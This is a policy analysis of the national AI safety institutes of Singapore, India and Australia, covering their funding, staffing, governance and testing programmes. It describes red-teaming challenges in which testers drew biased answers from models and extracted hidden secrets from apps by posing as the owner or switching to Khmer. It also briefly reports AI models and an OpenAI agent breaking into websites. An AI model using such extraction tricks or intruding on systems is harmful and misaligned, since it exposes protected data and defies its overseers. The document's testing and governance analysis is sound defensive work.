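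| Everyday harms | Red-teaming challenge on cultural bias (2024); red-teaming challenge on data leaks (2026); test of data leaks by AI agents, with South Korea (2026); studies of social effects; work on persuasive chatbots, with FAR.AI |
| Methods and governance | Joint tests across languages and of AI agents; translation of safety benchmarks, with Japan; study of AI judges' consistency across languages, with Canada; the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and a companion report on managing the risks of agents |

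The research that the centre presents as relevant to the institute has a similar slant. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page on the institute lists six academic projects, three at NTU, two at the government research agency A\*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. They deal with fairness, made-up answers, toxic images, explanations of AI decisions, verifiable computation and trust in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward. The last project could have some bearing on loss of control, but the centre files it under disinformation and hallucination. The same page warns that large companies' models could harm national security and public safety, but the centre has put its effort into other problems.

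### The 2024 red-teaming challenge

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) addresses the concern that most red teaming reflects North America and Western Europe. IMDA brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology to Singapore from nine Asian countries, after online workshops in which each country's team chose the biases that mattered most at home. Singapore's team chose race, religion and social class. India's added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

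The participants then tried to get biased answers out of language models, once in English and once in a regional language. They were told to behave like ordinary users, not hackers. Each country's participants tested three of four models, presented under code names: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which the national programme AI Singapore built for South-East Asian languages. Trained annotators decided which answers counted as biased.

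The participants submitted 2,209 answers and the annotators accepted 1,335, or about 60%. When 308 people repeated the exercise online in December, the annotators accepted a similar share, 1,887 of 3,104. In one accepted case, a participant asked which of Singapore's ethnic enclaves probably had the most crime, and the model replied that immigrant neighbourhoods tend to have higher crime rates. Flattering questions worked especially well. Models that might have refused to name the poorest city in China readily named the richest.

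At the in-person event, participants got 86.1% of the accepted answers with a single prompt, and 69.4% came from prompts in regional languages. The first figure partly reflects the scoring, which IMDA designed to encourage single prompts because they are easier to turn into automatic tests. The language gap partly reflects the participants, who, as IMDA acknowledges, may have been better at provoking a model in their own language. These counts can't give a failure rate, because people submitted only the answers they thought were biased. IMDA calls the results "indicative signals", which seems right.

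The method may prove more useful than the numbers. IMDA published it so that other countries could copy it, and said India was considering a similar exercise. IMDA also planned to build benchmarks from the data, because testing models with people is expensive. The British and American institutes were unlikely to produce a benchmark for bias in Thai or Malay, so this work probably adds something they would not have, though it helps reduce everyday harms.

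### The 2026 challenge and the test of agents

In January 2026 IMDA shifted its red teaming from bias in models to data leaks in the applications that companies build on them. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a contest with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. IMDA hid a piece of protected information in each of seven simulated apps, and participants had to prompt the app to reveal it. Simple tricks, such as claiming to be the app's owner, sometimes worked.

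One participant attacked the same app in English and in Khmer, Cambodia's main language. Extracting the app's secret took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but in Khmer the app revealed it as soon as the participant asked whether it knew any special words. A single app is weak evidence of how large the gap usually is. The result points in the same direction as the 2024 results and, unlike them, didn't depend on anyone's judgement about what counts as biased.

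IMDA also noticed that the same prompt could fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A tester who tries an attack once and sees the model refuse has therefore learned very little, whether the attack seeks a password or a step in making a weapon.

In a test with South Korea, reported in detail in June (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), the institute gave AI agents 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee. It checked for five kinds of leak, including those that occur when an agent fails to recognise that a password is sensitive or fails to notice that the reader is outside the company. The test falls under everyday harms, though the skills the testers gained would help them study agents that evade control. Much of the effort went into working out how to run such tests, since human and automated graders sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had done something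 wrong.

### How a finding becomes advice

IMDA's guidance is voluntary. It includes the Model AI Governance Frameworks, which are reference guides for companies that deploy AI, and AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to check their own systems. The findings about regional languages are the clearest example of how a test can inform advice.

In 2024 IMDA found signs that AI models' safeguards were weaker in languages other than English. The 2026 challenge tested apps, where the public most often encounters AI, and found the same weakness. According to GovInsider, the full report on the challenge recommended filters that detect a user's intent, systems that treat each of the AI's actions as potentially hostile, and extra safeguards for each language. IMDA's officials now tell developers to repeat their security tests before launch and to tune their safeguards for every language they offer.

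GovInsider doesn't name any IMDA framework that has adopted the recommendations, or any company that changed a product because of them. The closest example of an effect on a company comes from a different programme, IMDA's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies put their AI applications through outside testing. A Thai bank, Kasikornbank, submitted a chatbot that was meant only to explain staff benefits. The bank learned that, when asked about the stock market in Thai, the chatbot named specific shares in a way that a user could take for investment advice.

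Test results feed directly into advice because the same officials work on both and don't have to persuade another department to read them. But the university hardly appears in this example. If this example is typical, the Digital Trust Centre supplies Singapore with researchers and a recognised name, and IMDA would have produced much of the practical advice without the centre.

The language work could matter for catastrophic risk too. A model that protects a password poorly in Khmer may also be less reliable at refusing dangerous questions about pathogens in Khmer, and a terrorist with a translation tool could exploit that. Larger institutes may not have tested for this, because their testers work mainly in English. To run such tests, the Singapore institute would need people who know which biological questions are dangerous and, for the most capable models, the developer's cooperation. It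 mentions no test of this kind in its account of its work. This testing is probably the cheapest way for an institute with little money to make a real contribution to reducing catastrophic risk.

### Many calls for rules, no new duties

Ministers began to talk differently about frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 17 September Teo wrote that AI would need something like civil aviation's thousands of safety standards and regulations, but only "in time to come", according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. For now, she promised more testing, a stronger ability to evaluate advanced models, and practical guidance.

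Five days later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong backed a joint statement by more than 20 leaders that called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported. Singapore had no such requirement at home, and it gave up nothing by backing the statement. The two positions may be consistent, because companies could avoid a rule that Singapore imposed alone more easily than one that many countries shared.

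In October K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore wanted "full transparency immediately" from the big technology companies when something went wrong. This was a request, and companies that ignore it will face no penalty. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* reported the remark alongside a voluntary agreement between Anthropic and the digital ministry, one of several such deals. Later that month Wong suggested that willing countries try out a small scheme for reporting AI incidents, starting with common categories and a secure way to share the information, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He pointed out that governments rely on developers for what they know about frontier models, and that near misses may not trigger any existing duty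 to report.

AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament the government was still developing safeguards and standards for AI agents with industry as of November. None of these statements gives the institute compulsory powers or places a duty on a frontier developer. If Singapore did make testing before release mandatory, it would need a capable tester, and the institute's published work so far gives little sign that it could judge how useful a model would be to someone making a weapon.

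### What designation gained and what it cost

Designation was fast and cost little or nothing extra at the time. It also gave the government access to researchers it might have struggled to hire, since the centre can draw on several universities and on A\*STAR. A university-based institute is a sensible choice for testing how AI behaves in Asian languages, because the work is open, the data isn't dangerous, and linguists and sociologists are easier to find at a university than in a security agency.

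The arrangement is poorly suited to work on catastrophic risks, partly because of what universities reward. Academics advance by publishing new findings, and doctoral students need a topic that will last several years. Safety testing often means running known tests on a newly released model and reporting that little has changed, which is useful to a minister but does almost nothing for a student. The centre's aims also steer it towards commercial work, since they include creating intellectual property and helping companies adopt its technology. It also features joint laboratories that NTU runs with Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company. Those partners have good reason to care about fraud and privacy, but little reason to pay for research on models that escape human control.

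Distance from the security agencies is probably the greater drawback. Singapore has put its institute in a university, where staff publish openly and many may lack the clearance to see secret information about attackers. The Cyber Security Agency, which protects the country's networks, works separately on the security of AI agents. It and IMDA have both worked with the non-profit FAR.AI, but on different projects.

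There are two reasons not to overstate this. IMDA is a government agency and can involve others. Its June 2026 agreement with Microsoft provides for other agencies to join talks on access to frontier models, according to TechNode Global. A university may also be freer than a ministry to publish an embarrassing result, although this one depends on IMDA for its grant.

The government could reduce the distance without starting again by lending the institute a few security-cleared specialists from the Cyber Security Agency and the defence laboratories, and keeping their most sensitive work off campus. This would cost far less than a British-style institute, and the end of the grant in 2027 would be an obvious time to do it.

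## India's institute, a hub with partner universities

India announced a new institute and then invited universities, companies and government bodies to become parts of it, whereas Singapore gave the title of safety institute to a centre that already had a host, a grant and a director. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced India's institute on 30 January 2025, according to *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a notice from NeGD, the ministry's e-governance division. Nearly two years later, the government is paying for 13 research projects on safe and trustworthy AI but seems not to have formally set up the institute that should direct such work.

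### What the government has announced, and what operates

By December 2024 the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about what an institute should do and how it should work, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament. The day after Vaishnaw's announcement, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) outlined the plan. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme to build up the country's AI industry, would "incubate" the institute, and research bodies and companies would join and take up projects.

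Official descriptions since then conflict. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already at work. Two months later the government advertised for a director, whose duties would include deciding the institute's scope. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that on 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add projects once it had formally established the institute. According to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, officials said on 24 November that the government was still considering an AI safety institute.

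Shrivastava's remark is the best evidence of the four, because he helps to run the programme and had no obvious reason to understate its progress. The November report is harder to interpret. The officials may have meant a bigger body that would test models under a new law, or the report may have overlooked the earlier announcement. That month Mint's *AI governance* (2026), a review by a fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, said work was under way to make the institute operational.

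So far, India has a working grant programme that selects, funds and monitors research on trustworthy AI. One indication of its scale is that IndiaAI advertised in January 2026 for one assistant manager to track the safety projects' milestones and prepare reports for senior staff (IndiaAI, 2026). Candidates needed experience in technology policy and project management, but not in testing AI models.

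### How the hub and its partners should work together

The institute has a central office, the hub, which decides what needs doing and divides the work among partner institutions, the spokes. According to IndiaAI, each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" to do its share, and the hub can change a partner's tasks as the technology changes. The institute's mandate covers research on Indian tools and benchmarks, frameworks and guidelines for AI governance, training, and strengthening the country's "preparedness for next-generation AI systems". Only the last clearly points towards frontier models, and IndiaAI doesn't explain what it would involve.

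IndiaAI opened its call for partners on 9 May 2025 and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Universities, research bodies, government agencies, start-ups and other legal entities in India could apply if they had expertise in AI and suitable facilities. Each organisation could send one proposal, and IndiaAI encouraged joint bids with clear roles. It planned to allocate work according to the partners' expertise and the help they had offered. In reported remarks more than a year after the deadline, Shrivastava discussed the 13 projects but named no partner that was running a cell.

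A network like this could suit India well because no single university covers all the country's main languages, and a partner in Tamil Nadu can test a chatbot in Tamil more easily than an office in Delhi can. Government agencies may also apply, so the institute could bring in laboratories whose staff already handle secret information, which Singapore's university centre may find difficult. But the network needs a strong hub to notice when two cells are doing the same test, check that their results are comparable, and combine them into advice a minister can use. A hub made up mainly of project managers couldn't judge whether a partner's test was any good. The rules also allow companies to become partners, so the hub would have to keep a firm from testing its own products or its rivals'.

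Digital India Corporation's *Director* (2026), the job notice with a deadline of 2 June, lists the director's tasks: set up the partnerships, recruit a team, commission research, oversee model evaluations and red teaming, represent the institute abroad, and advise the "competent authority" on emerging risks. The notice doesn't define that authority, but it is presumably a senior official in the mission or the ministry. By 1 October the government had apparently not filled the post. In an article published that day, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri, also of the Observer Research Foundation, wrote that AI development would not pause for a hiring cycle.

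The institute has little formal independence. IndiaAI is an "independent business division" of the Digital India Corporation, but the ministry set it up to carry out the mission, and Vaishnaw's officials can redirect it without asking Parliament. The director is on contract. In its January notice for the assistant manager, IndiaAI reserved the right to dismiss contract staff with a month's notice or a month's pay. If the director's terms are similar, a director who published a finding that embarrassed the government would have little protection.

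The same mission also pays for Indian companies to build AI models, so it would be testing products it had helped to create. This is a conflict of interest, much like the one at Singapore's IMDA, but it could also give the institute some leverage. In November 2026 the ministry unveiled three models developed with the mission's support. One of them, EKA-1, can run code and work on machines cut off from the internet. Once a customer runs such a model on an isolated machine, outsiders can't watch how it behaves, which makes testing before release more valuable. The mission could require this testing as a condition of funding, without a new law. The requirement wouldn't apply to foreign developers, who build the most capable models.

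### One rupee in 500

The institute belongs to Safe and Trusted AI, one of the IndiaAI Mission's seven parts, or "pillars". The pillar's allocation is Rs 20.46 crore over five years (a crore is ten million), according to ministry figures in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The whole mission has Rs 10,371.92 crore, so safety gets about 0.2%. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies, and more than 200 times as much for computing power.

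At roughly 60 rupees to the Australian dollar, the five-year allocation is worth about A$3.4 million, about as much as Australia's institute received for its first financial year.

This small sum wasn't meant to pay for an institute. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, ten months before Vaishnaw's announcement, and the ministry told the committee that the pillar was for "Responsible AI projects", including checklists that developers could use to assess themselves. If the 13 projects shared the entire allocation, they would average about Rs 1.6 crore each, and nothing would be left for a director, testers or the partners' cells. An institute that tested frontier models would need a new budget, and there is no sign of one yet. *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (Financial Express, 2026) gave the same allocation in November, though the newspaper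 may have reprinted the original table.

Spending has fallen far behind the plan. The Financial Express, using the ministry's budget documents, reports that the whole mission spent Rs 19.25 crore in the year to March 2025. The government budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for the following year, cut that to Rs 800 crore, and then budgeted Rs 1,000 crore for the year to March 2027. Even if the mission spends the full Rs 800 crore and Rs 1,000 crore, it will have used less than 18% of its total budget in three of its five years.

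The newspaper doesn't report safety spending separately. At the mission's overall pace, the safety pillar would have spent about Rs 3.6 crore by March 2027. The real figure could be much higher, because research grants are easier to pay out than large computing contracts. A shortage of cash across the mission probably doesn't explain the institute's slow start, because the mission has repeatedly had more money available than it could use.

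### Thirteen funded projects

The government chose the projects in two rounds. In October 2024 it picked eight from more than 2,000 proposals, according to the state broadcaster's News On AIR (2024). It opened the second round on 10 December 2024 and announced five winners on 7 October 2025, after a committee had considered more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Both rounds began before Vaishnaw announced the institute. Shrivastava gave the same total of 13 a year after the government announced the second set of winners.

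The table sorts the projects by the harm they study. IIT, IIIT and NIT are families of national technology institutes, and DIAT is the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology. Details of the first eight come from an annexe published by the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office.

| Subject | Number | Projects and main hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 0 | None |
| Offensive cyber | 0 | None |
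| Loss of control | 0 | None |
| Everyday harms | 9 | **Deepfakes:** detection framework Saakshya (IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras); audio, video and signature forgery (IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service); fake voices (IIT Kharagpur). **Bias:** training data (IIT Roorkee); health care (NIT Raipur); fairness certification (IIIT Delhi); farming advice (Digital Futures Lab, Karya). **Privacy:** secure machine learning (IIT Delhi and others); crowd monitoring (DIAT Pune, Mindgraph) |
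| Methods and governance | 4 | Machine unlearning (IIT Jodhpur); audits that involve citizens (Civic Data Labs); risk assessment of language models (Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham); attack testing of AI models (Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad) |

The crowd-monitoring project fits awkwardly because it could as easily cause an everyday harm as prevent one. It is meant to recognise what people in a crowded place are doing, give reasons that a human can follow, and protect privacy.

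Some of the projects could plausibly reach practical use. The forgery project includes the state forensic service of Himachal Pradesh, so one likely user is already helping to build the tool. The team wants its detector to work even when a forger tries to fool it, and on recordings unlike those it was trained on. Detectors that do well in a laboratory often fail in both cases. The farming project plans a public benchmark for gender bias in language models that advise farmers. No one in London or San Francisco is likely to build one, so it could add a lot.

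Two of the projects could be useful against catastrophic risks. Machine unlearning means removing particular material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The IIT Jodhpur team is working on openly available models, and developers could in principle use its method to remove knowledge about pathogens before releasing a model. The project's stated aim doesn't specify what to remove, and someone with the weights might be able to train the knowledge back in. Anvil, the attack-testing tool, looks for weaknesses in language models. It covers attacks on models, not attacks by them, but its developers will learn skills useful for testing any kind of safeguard.

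There is little evidence of results so far. The Mint review cautions that the effectiveness of such measures "remains to be assessed". In October 2026, when the oldest projects were two years old, Mayank Vatsa said at the same conference as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Vatsa is a professor at IIT Jodhpur, one of the host universities. He may have been using a narrow definition, and Chaudhuri says that work on Indian benchmarks is under way.

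### No sign of a frontier test

The institute has almost certainly not tested a frontier model. It has no confirmed director or testing staff, and Chaudhuri wrote in October that no Indian body, public or private, was dedicated solely to testing foreign or Indian models released to Indian users. Indian specialists helped test models for caste bias in Singapore's 2024 red-teaming challenge, but IMDA ran the exercise and published the results.

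India would need developers' cooperation to test closed models before release, but it could start sooner with open-weight models. The mission had brought more than 45,000 specialised AI chips into its shared computing scheme by June 2026, and the Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80% were unused. A few thousand hours of that computing time would be enough for a useful set of tests, such as checking whether a Chinese open-weight model refuses dangerous questions in Hindi as reliably as it does in English. India therefore has the hardware, but it seems to lack a team to design the tests and judge the answers.

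### The 2025 Guidelines and a delayed consultation

In November 2025 the government published the India AI Governance Guidelines. They contain seven principles, which the government calls sutras, and recommendations in six areas: infrastructure, training, regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. The guidelines create no duties for developers, which fits the government's light-touch approach and its preference for adapting existing laws.

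The Mint review describes the institute as one of three bodies in the structure that the Guidelines proposed. The other two are the AI Governance and Economic Group, which coordinates the ministries, and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which gives technical and policy advice. The ministry set up both in April 2026, before the institute. The institute would presumably supply the research and test results they need, since IndiaAI had already given it the job of developing tools and benchmarks. In the meantime, the expert committee can read other countries' findings, but it can learn little from them about how models behave in Marathi or in an Indian clinic.

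Other regulators have moved faster, mostly on everyday harms. In February 2026 the ministry added duties for online platforms that carry deepfakes and other synthetic content. The central bank published draft guidelines on the risks of models used in finance, and in October the telecoms regulator proposed incident reporting. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, released a plan for dealing with AI-assisted cyberattacks in May and guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems in November. CERT-In's work comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, but it focuses mainly on defending networks rather than finding out what frontier models can do.

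A broader law may follow. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, covering safety, cybersecurity and the benefits and harms of AI, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. On 25 November S Krishnan, the ministry's top official, said the papers were in their final stages, according to Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*. But on 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

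If that explanation is the real one, it suggests that frontier models have begun to affect Indian policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* had already cited unnamed sources who said the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. They described a draft law in its final stages, with a possible 60-day consultation and a possible bill in Parliament's Budget Session, which usually starts around the end of January. Officials cited by NDTV described a slower process, in which the government would consult ministries and then the public before it began drafting a law. They also said it wanted to rely on existing laws where it could. A bill early in 2027 therefore looks optimistic.

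If the law requires tests before launch, somebody will have to run them or check the companies' own tests. Officials cited by NDTV listed testing standards among the main aims of the new framework and thought a safety institute could help develop the necessary skills. This work might give the institute a clear purpose and perhaps some indirect power, but it would have to hire testers while the rules were taking effect.

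### Everyday harms first?

A ministry release quoted by New Kerala (2026) lists the safety pillar's subjects as bias, unlearning, privacy, auditing, deepfakes, risk assessment and ethics. When Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper, he called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and made them a major focus, according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, described India's philosophy as "AI for all". Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that he said poorer countries had to close their capacity gaps before they could take a meaningful part in governing AI.

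Part of the argument concerns present harms. India has more than 900 million internet users, by the ministry's count, and scammers can already rob them by faking a relative's voice. Officials also regard being left out of AI as a harm. A background paper from the Press Information Bureau presents AI as a way to widen social inclusion, so a model that works badly in Indian languages denies people a benefit the government wants them to have.

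With Rs 20 crore, India can't compete with Britain's biologists and hackers, but Chaudhuri thinks a well-run Indian institute could become the first trusted one in the Global South to set benchmarks that matter to developing countries. That might also give India more influence in negotiations over global standards, where he fears it could end up following rules written by others.

The objection to this approach is that it does not protect Indians from a catastrophe. A pathogen designed with a model's help would spread across borders, and India's crowded cities would leave it badly exposed. Everyday harms already have regulators, courts and police, though imperfect ones, while nobody in India has the job of finding out whether a new frontier model could help someone make a weapon. An institute's initial funding might therefore do more good if it went to that neglected work. In his October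 remarks, Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for guardrails, but none of his 13 projects studies anything like them.

The argument that larger institutes will find the dangers and warn everyone else was more convincing when companies were sharing their models freely with the British. India also has no guarantee that another government would pass on a sensitive finding quickly, and its officials would need enough expertise to understand the warning. Chaudhuri makes a similar point about the armed forces, writing that officers want to know whether a model suits their purposes and should not have to rely on the company that sold it.

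India can work on catastrophic risk through the subjects it already prioritises. For example, it could test whether models refuse dangerous questions in Hindi, Bengali or Tamil, much as Singapore could in South-East Asian languages. The hub-and-spoke design makes this fairly easy to arrange, because a language department and a defence laboratory could each set up a cell, and the laboratory could keep the most sensitive results secret.

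Kazim Rizvi, who runs the technology policy think tank The Dialogue, defends India's gradual approach to regulation. He told NDTV that sector regulators were responding to the risks they saw, and that experience would show where India needed new rules. Learning from experience works for investment advice or loan decisions, where mistakes are frequent, but much less well for a disaster that might happen once, because the experience would come too late.

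India's priorities are reasonable for a first set of research grants, but harder to defend as the whole programme of a national institute. The mission has large sums unspent, and another 0.2% of its budget would double the money for safety.

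## Australia's institute, a small unit in a government department

By October 2026, India had apparently still not found a director for its institute, but Australia had a small team at work inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The unit opened on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*, two years after Australia signed the Seoul Declaration. In those two years, the government considered binding rules on AI and dropped them, so the institute is partly a substitute for them.

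### From mandatory guardrails to existing law

In September 2024 the department consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, and on whether to write them into existing laws or pass a new one. It also released a voluntary standard with ten guardrails, most of them the same, for companies to follow in the meantime. The fourth is to test a model before deploying it and monitor it afterwards. Failure First, a blog about how AI systems fail, points out that a company that skips the test faces no direct federal penalty, though a regulator might later cite the omission as evidence of carelessness if the system hurt somebody.

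Two months after the consultation opened, a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses. The government responded sixteen months later, after it had already decided against such a law.

Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, announced the institute in November 2025. Charlton gave the main argument for it at the press conference. He said any rules the government made that day would be out of date within six to twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning (transcript in Ayres, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, 2025). This is a good argument against writing technical detail into a statute but a weaker one against having a statute at all, because Parliament can pass a general duty and let a regulator update the standards beneath it.

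The National AI Plan followed on 2 December. It has three goals: capture the opportunity of AI, spread the benefits, and keep Australians safe. For the third goal, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* relies on existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection and online safety. Most of these laws apply whatever technology a company uses. Each regulator remains responsible for AI harms in its own field and reports any gaps in the law to the institute. The government promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. Rajesh Johnsam, a business lecturer at Flinders University, complained in comments collected by the science news service Scimex that safety came last in the plan, as Actions 7 to 9.

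Charlton was still defending this approach in July 2026. In a speech his office published as *AI Safety Forum*, he described it as "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". He has a point about everyday harms, because the medicines regulator already knows how to judge a diagnostic tool and a general AI regulator would have to learn. But no sector regulator in Australia is responsible for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

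In the same speech, Charlton said that Australia doesn't let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification and should not let unaligned AI systems into its critical infrastructure. An aviation authority can ground a plane, but the approach he was defending gave no Australian body a similar power over frontier models. Four months later, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, the government announced a regulator that will be able to impose penalties (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

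### Three goals and no powers

The institute's goals are to analyse and test new AI models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to emerging risks and harms, and shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests.

The National AI Plan divides the institute's work into upstream risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built and trained it, and downstream harms, which people suffer when somebody uses the model. For example, a model's ability to find security flaws would be an upstream risk, and a hospital losing its records to an attacker who used the model would be a downstream harm. The institute is supposed to produce its own technical findings on upstream risks, while for downstream harms it mostly gathers information and passes it to the regulators.

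The original announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week later, the plan had the institute supporting existing regulators to do this. In its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) stated that the institute "will not be a regulator", and Charlton told the July forum that it works closely with regulators without being one. The announcement may have been loosely drafted, since no minister has proposed a statute for the institute. But anyone who read only the announcement could reasonably have expected the institute to be able to check companies itself, not just advise the regulators that do.

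The second goal depends most on other people. For example, the consumer regulator might notice that chatbots are giving dangerous financial advice and tell the institute. The institute would then test several chatbots, explain why they give it, and advise ministers if the law has a gap. This could work well where a regulator exists and has noticed a problem. For catastrophic risks, the institute would have to start the process itself and find a minister willing to act.

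### The people and their department

Kate Conroy leads the institute as general manager for AI governance. She is a philosopher and air force reservist who led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. Professor Paul Salmon was due to start in July 2026 as research lead for safety science, the study of how accidents happen in complicated systems of people and machines. Charlton said the team also includes people who have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, but he gave no headcount.

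These look like sensible first appointments. A safety scientist brings methods from older industries that most AI researchers have never learned, and former staff of the UK institute know which mistakes it made. The two institutes may also exchange staff under a May 2026 agreement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

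Australia also put its institute closer to the security agencies than Singapore did. The institute's web page lists the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence, as a technical partner, alongside CSIRO, the national science agency. Staff of a government department can obtain security clearances, though there is no public evidence that the institute has used secret information in its tests.

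The drawback is that the department also promotes the AI industry. Its National AI Centre helps businesses adopt AI and turns the institute's findings into guidance for them. Charlton denies that this conflicts with the institute's work. He argues that people will use AI more if they trust it, and in June he cited surveys in which only 36% of Australians said they trusted it. The argument holds for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because patients will notice and stop using it. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, where the department faces the same conflict as Singapore's IMDA.

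The institute also has no statute or board to protect it. Ayres dismissed this worry at a Senate hearing in early 2026, saying he had "no apprehensions" about the department's capacity to give him frank and fearless advice, as Dudley-Nicholson reported. But advice to a minister is private, so an institute that mainly advises can be honest with the government while the public learns nothing. Much of its value to other countries and to researchers would come from what it publishes.

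### What A$29.9 million buys

The institute's budget is A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million in the first. Australia's financial year ends on 30 June, so the institute was open for only the last four weeks of 2025–26, and most of the A$3.5 million must have been spent on setting it up. The remaining A$26.4 million averages A$8.8 million a year over the following three years.

The Australian Government says the institute will receive A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, with no end date. That is about a tenth less than the average for the previous three years, in a field where costs are rising. The lack of an end date is still an advantage over Singapore's university centre, whose grant runs out in September 2027, because a researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job will care whether the new one is still funded in year five.

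As a rough illustration, if a specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, A$8.8 million pays for 35 people and nothing else. The institute will have fewer testers than that, because it also has to pay for computing, travel and outside contracts, and some of its staff must work with regulators or foreign governments. A team of ten or fifteen testers might be realistic, which is enough to do good work on one or two subjects but hardly enough to cover biology, cyber and loss of control at once.

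### The argument over money

David Pocock, an independent senator, questioned the budget at the Senate hearing, comparing it with the British and Canadian budgets. He also asked why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment. He thought the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI. Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment", was still recruiting, and would get "stronger and better over time". He also said the government was setting it up much like the British and Canadian institutes, which are also inside government departments.

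Ayres's comparison is about structure, whereas Pocock had asked about money. The two foreign examples differ widely in funding. Canada's institute gets A$10 million a year, not much more than the A$8.8 million a year Australia's gets after its set-up year. Britain's gets nearly 14 times as much as Australia's. The gap is growing, since the British government announced another £120 million for its institute in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That addition is more than seven times the Australian institute's four-year budget.

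Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, asked for up to A$100 million a year for the institute in an April 2026 article in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. She called this a rounding error in a federal budget of A$735 billion, of which it would be about one dollar in every 7,350. Her case is mainly economic. She argues that businesses that test and certify AI tend to gather where the institutions are credible, and that a government without expert advice may regulate so cautiously that it crushes an industry.

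She also argues that Britain's institute got to test Anthropic's Mythos model early because of its funding, while Australia had no such chance. This is probably half right. Companies value skilled testers, and hiring them takes money. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the British institute had a head start of two and a half years, and in September Anthropic still declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before release. An Australian institute with A$100 million might well have better testers but still lack early access to the models.

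People in the field also wanted a larger budget. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, surveyed 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025. According to Failure First, 77% recommended at least A$25 million a year, nearly three times what the institute will get, and more than half suggested over A$50 million. The respondents have an interest in a larger budget, since many of them would like to work for the institute or win its contracts.

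Their answers about their own careers deserve more weight. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that more than half would not take a job at the institute if its budget were under A$10 million a year, and its budget is just under that. People don't always do what they tell a survey, and Conroy has evidently hired some good staff anyway. But a larger share, 90%, said that an overly bureaucratic culture would put them off, and more money wouldn't fix that. A unit inside a department has to work with public service pay scales and approval chains, so the institute's place in a department may deter as many recruits as its small budget does.

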